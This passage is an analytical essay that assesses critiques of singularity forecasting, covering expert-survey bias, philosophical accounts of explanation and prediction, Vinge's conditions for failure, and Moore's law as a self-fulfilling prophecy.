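In their account, Vinge set the pattern by combining accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion and competition. Kurzweil then extended the trend in computing to the whole history of the universe. Bostrom was more cautious in 2009. He said a "posthuman" future depended on technological trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought likely but not guaranteed.

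Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, distances himself from the singularity movement in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. According to Fisher and Severini, he sometimes treats exponential growth as a built-in property of technology and sometimes attributes it to demand, production costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. They object that he avoids claiming the universe has a purpose only by treating technology as having its own fate.

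This criticism is fair when applied to the idea that technology grows exponentially by its nature, because that idea only restates the growth. It does not apply to explanations based on demand, costs and incentives, which are ordinary causes that economists can measure. Fisher and Severini also call the strong position "teleological", but this confuses certainty with purpose. Vinge thought competition would force people to keep advancing the technology, and someone can be certain that a cause will have its effect without believing that history has a goal.

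Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions: whether intelligence can be non-biological, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that slow further progress. They write that none of the answers can be scientifically proven. Even if they are right, evidence can still support or weaken an answer. On bottlenecks, they themselves cite measurements of falling research productivity.

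They accuse Modis of assuming what he tries to explain. An S-curve suits a quantity with a natural maximum, such as the percentage of people who use the internet, but Modis applies it to history in general. They mention his forecast for American internet use, which put the ceiling too low, as use has since reached about 92%. This example doesn't support the accusation, because a percentage has a natural maximum, and a forecast that could be proved wrong was not circular. The accusation fits his general claim that all natural growth follows S-curves much better, since he can describe any growth that has not levelled off as an unfinished S-curve.

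### Whether Bostrom's surveys returned an assumption

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used surveys of experts, rather than Vinge's or Kurzweil's arguments, to estimate how soon human-level machine intelligence might arrive. The surveys suggested that it was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini suspect that the arguments he rejected still influenced the survey answers, because ideas about the singularity were common among the people who responded.

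They point to the sample in a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller. Only 31% of the people who received the survey answered it, and about 68% of those who did came from conferences that the two had run. People who think AGI is important were probably more likely to attend and reply. Müller and Bostrom had acknowledged this problem.

These figures show that the sample could have been biased, but not that the respondents believed in a singularity or that this belief affected their answers. Comparing the survey's groups gives a rough check. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040 among people from a conference on AGI, 2048 among people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among a group of highly cited AI researchers. The conference groups gave earlier dates, as Fisher and Severini would expect, but by no more than ten years.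 Without those groups, the survey would still have supported Bostrom's conclusion about the middle of the century.

However, only 29 of the 100 highly cited researchers replied, so that group may have been biased too. Researchers could also have absorbed ideas about the singularity without going to such conferences. Fisher and Severini's suspicion is therefore reasonable, but to show that it is correct, they would need to know why the respondents chose their dates.

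### What it takes to explain an event that has not happened

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, the philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argued that to explain an event, one deduces it from general laws and facts about the situation beforehand. For example, if someone puts a mercury thermometer in hot water, the mercury briefly drops before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room inside. Then the mercury warms up and expands more than the glass did. Hempel and Oppenheim also required the laws and facts to be testable and true.

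Hempel and Oppenheim thought that a prediction has the same structure as an explanation. The same argument explains an event if we already know that it happened, and predicts the event if we give the argument beforehand. They concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. On this account, nobody can explain the singularity yet, but we could predict it from suitable laws and facts, which cannot include the fact that it will occur.

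Later philosophers found that explanation and prediction do not always go together. People can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm, and the same may be true of predicting growth from a growth curve. Michael Scriven gave an example of an explanation that doesn't allow prediction. Paresis, a form of paralysis, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most of them never get it. Syphilis therefore explains a case of paresis that doctors could not have predicted. Similarly, if a singularity occurs, historians may be right to explain it by the chips and research of the 2020s, even though it may have been avoidable.

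To avoid circularity, an account of the singularity has to start from conditions that people can check beforehand, describe how those conditions lead to a singularity, and name results that would count against it. Good's argument can meet this standard. The condition is a machine that designs better machines than people can, the mechanism is repeated redesign, and rapidly shrinking gains from one generation to the next would count against the argument. Appeals to cosmic destiny fail the standard because they rely on purposes built into the universe, and Hempel and Oppenheim reject such explanations as untestable.

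### Vinge's signs of failure

Vinge is one of the few believers in the singularity to have described what the world would look like if it were not coming. In 1993 he expected that, in that case, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s. The result would be a golden age of powerful machines that never "wake up", but also an end of progress.

Vinge described the process in more detail in his 2007 talk. He imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody learns to write the software for intelligent machines, and by 2040 elderly enthusiasts in nursing homes are asking where the singularity is. In this scenario, projects that try to use the growing power of hardware fail more and more spectacularly. Customers then stop paying for better chips, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law ends before it reaches any physical limit. With fewer new computers to support it,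 research on materials eventually stagnates too.

| Sign of failure | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hardware levels off in the early 2000s | Processors' clock speeds stopped rising much around 2005 because the chips got too hot, but computing per dollar kept improving. |
| People still have to create the software | AI systems write code and complete some research tasks unaided, though people still supply most of the central ideas. |
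| Organisations have to abandon huge software projects | Some did. In 2011, for example, the British government announced that it was dismantling its national programme for health-service computing. |
| Demand for better hardware falls | AI companies spend enormous sums on chips. |

In both the 2007 talk and *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), Vinge thought that simple, regular hardware such as memory might keep improving even if the singularity failed to happen. Cheaper memory is therefore no evidence against the Age of Failed Dreams, though the automation of programming is quite strong evidence.

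The less likely that evidence would be without a singularity, the more it supports one. Suppose someone thinks a singularity is 50% likely, and that useful AI programmers have a 95% chance of appearing if a singularity is coming and a 50% chance if not. If these programmers appear, the person should raise their estimate to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.25), or about 66%. If the programmers had a 90% chance of appearing even without a singularity, the estimate should rise only to about 51%. If someone would have counted any result as a sign of the singularity, the two chances are equal and no result can change their estimate.

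Vinge's list also covers only one way the singularity could fail to happen. It leaves out the possibility that AI writes excellent software but the gains from each new generation shrink, or that governments ban further development. In 2007 he deliberately set aside most catastrophes, although he thought cycles of disaster and recovery more plausible than a long golden age. His signs are vague too, since he did not specify how many projects would have to fail. Still, they describe a future that could have happened and would have counted against his view.

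### Expectations as causes

A future event can seem to help cause itself when people act with it in mind. A student may work hard to become a doctor and never get the degree. On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, the student's present desire and the belief that studying will satisfy it cause the work. Expecting a singularity can affect the present in the same way, by leading people to invest in it, work on it or try to prevent it.

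Sometimes these effects make the expected event more likely. In 1948 Merton, the sociologist who studied repeated discoveries, used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to make it true. In his example, customers hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, so they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. This explanation isn't circular, because the rumour comes before the withdrawals and the withdrawals come before the failure.

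Moore's law may be a technological example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He extended the trend for ten years, from about 60 components to about 64,000, to argue that chips would make electronics cheap. In *Gordon E. Moore* (Gibbs, 1997), a *Scientific American* interview, he said that the law had in one respect become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive. Their trade association drew up road maps to keep the industry on it, and each company tried to get ahead. Moore estimated that the industry was spending $20–30 billion a year on research and development.

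But the trend Moore described began before chipmakers treated it as a target. Moore told Fortune (2002) that Intel at first just improved its chips as fast as made sense, and that it had really pushed to keep up with his law only over the last few generations of technology. Publishing the original forecast also did not hold the industry to that pace. In 1975 Moore correctly predicted that the number of components on a chip would soon double only every two years, even though everyone in the industry could read his earlier, faster forecast.

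Bits&Chips, a trade magazine, reports a rival explanation by Wally Rhines, a former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics. He attributes the steady pace to the learning curve, the tendency of manufacturers to get better at making a product as they make more of it. In its usual form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

cost = *a*·*n*^(−*b*)

where *n* is the number of units made so far, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. If *n* grows exponentially at rate *g*, cost falls exponentially at rate *bg*, even if nobody has set a target. Production has to keep growing, of course. Moore's remarks suggest why it did, since customers bought much more computer memory whenever the price fell.

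Kurzweil faced a similar challenge in 2001. Randy Isaac, IBM's head of basic science, called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil replied that computing had been improving exponentially since the machines used in the 1890 American census, long before integrated circuits existed. This shows that exponential progress in computing does not need Moore's law as a target, but it does not rule out a later effect. By Kurzweil's own figures, the trend sped up during the twentieth century, and the road maps could have contributed to the later pace.

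### Belief in inevitable AI

Fisher and Severini make a similar claim about AI, that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They assert this in their conclusion without testing it. They also credit Vinge with noticing how strong the competitive pressure is among people who believe AGI is inevitable, but in 1993 Vinge attributed that pressure to the advantages of each advance in automation. Those advantages would tempt even someone who had never heard of the singularity. Investors may likewise be funding AI because people buy it, as the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest.

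Belief that AGI is inevitable could reduce efforts to build it, since someone who expects others to build it anyway might leave the expense to them. The belief is most likely to encourage a race between rivals who would hold back if they trusted each other to do the same, because it removes that trust. Both then build, and each sees the other's work as proof that nobody could have stopped AGI. To test how often this happens, researchers would have to compare what companies and governments believed before they invested, and separate belief in inevitability from the hope of profit.

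A simple model shows what would follow if belief did matter a great deal. Let *x* be the probability that investors give to success. The more confident they are, the more they spend, so the actual probability of success, *F*(*x*), depends on *x*. Suppose that

*F*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³

and that investors repeatedly adjust their confidence to match the actual probability. If they start at 60%, their confidence rises to 65%, 72%, 80% and 90%, and continues towards 100%. If they start at 40%, it falls to 35%, 28%, 20% and 10%, and continues towards zero. Optimists and pessimists would each see events confirm their view, although the technology is the same in both cases.

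In this model, success is not fated even when it is nearly certain, because it would not have happened if investors had been less confident. People can change one another's minds, though a single investor might have too little influence to matter. If *F*(*x*) were 98% regardless of what investors thought, success would be robust, but their belief would explain almost nothing. The more someone credits belief with bringing AGI about, the less they can claim that it would have come whatever people believed.

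In Britain, expectations about AI have both reduced and increased research funding. In 1973 a pessimistic report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the government to cut support for AI research. Ten years later, after Japan announced an ambitious plan for intelligent "fifth-generation" computers, Britain and the United States each started a large new computing programme. The prospect of these machines had alarmed Japan's rivals enough to start a race, but Japan's project ended in the early 1990s without producing them.
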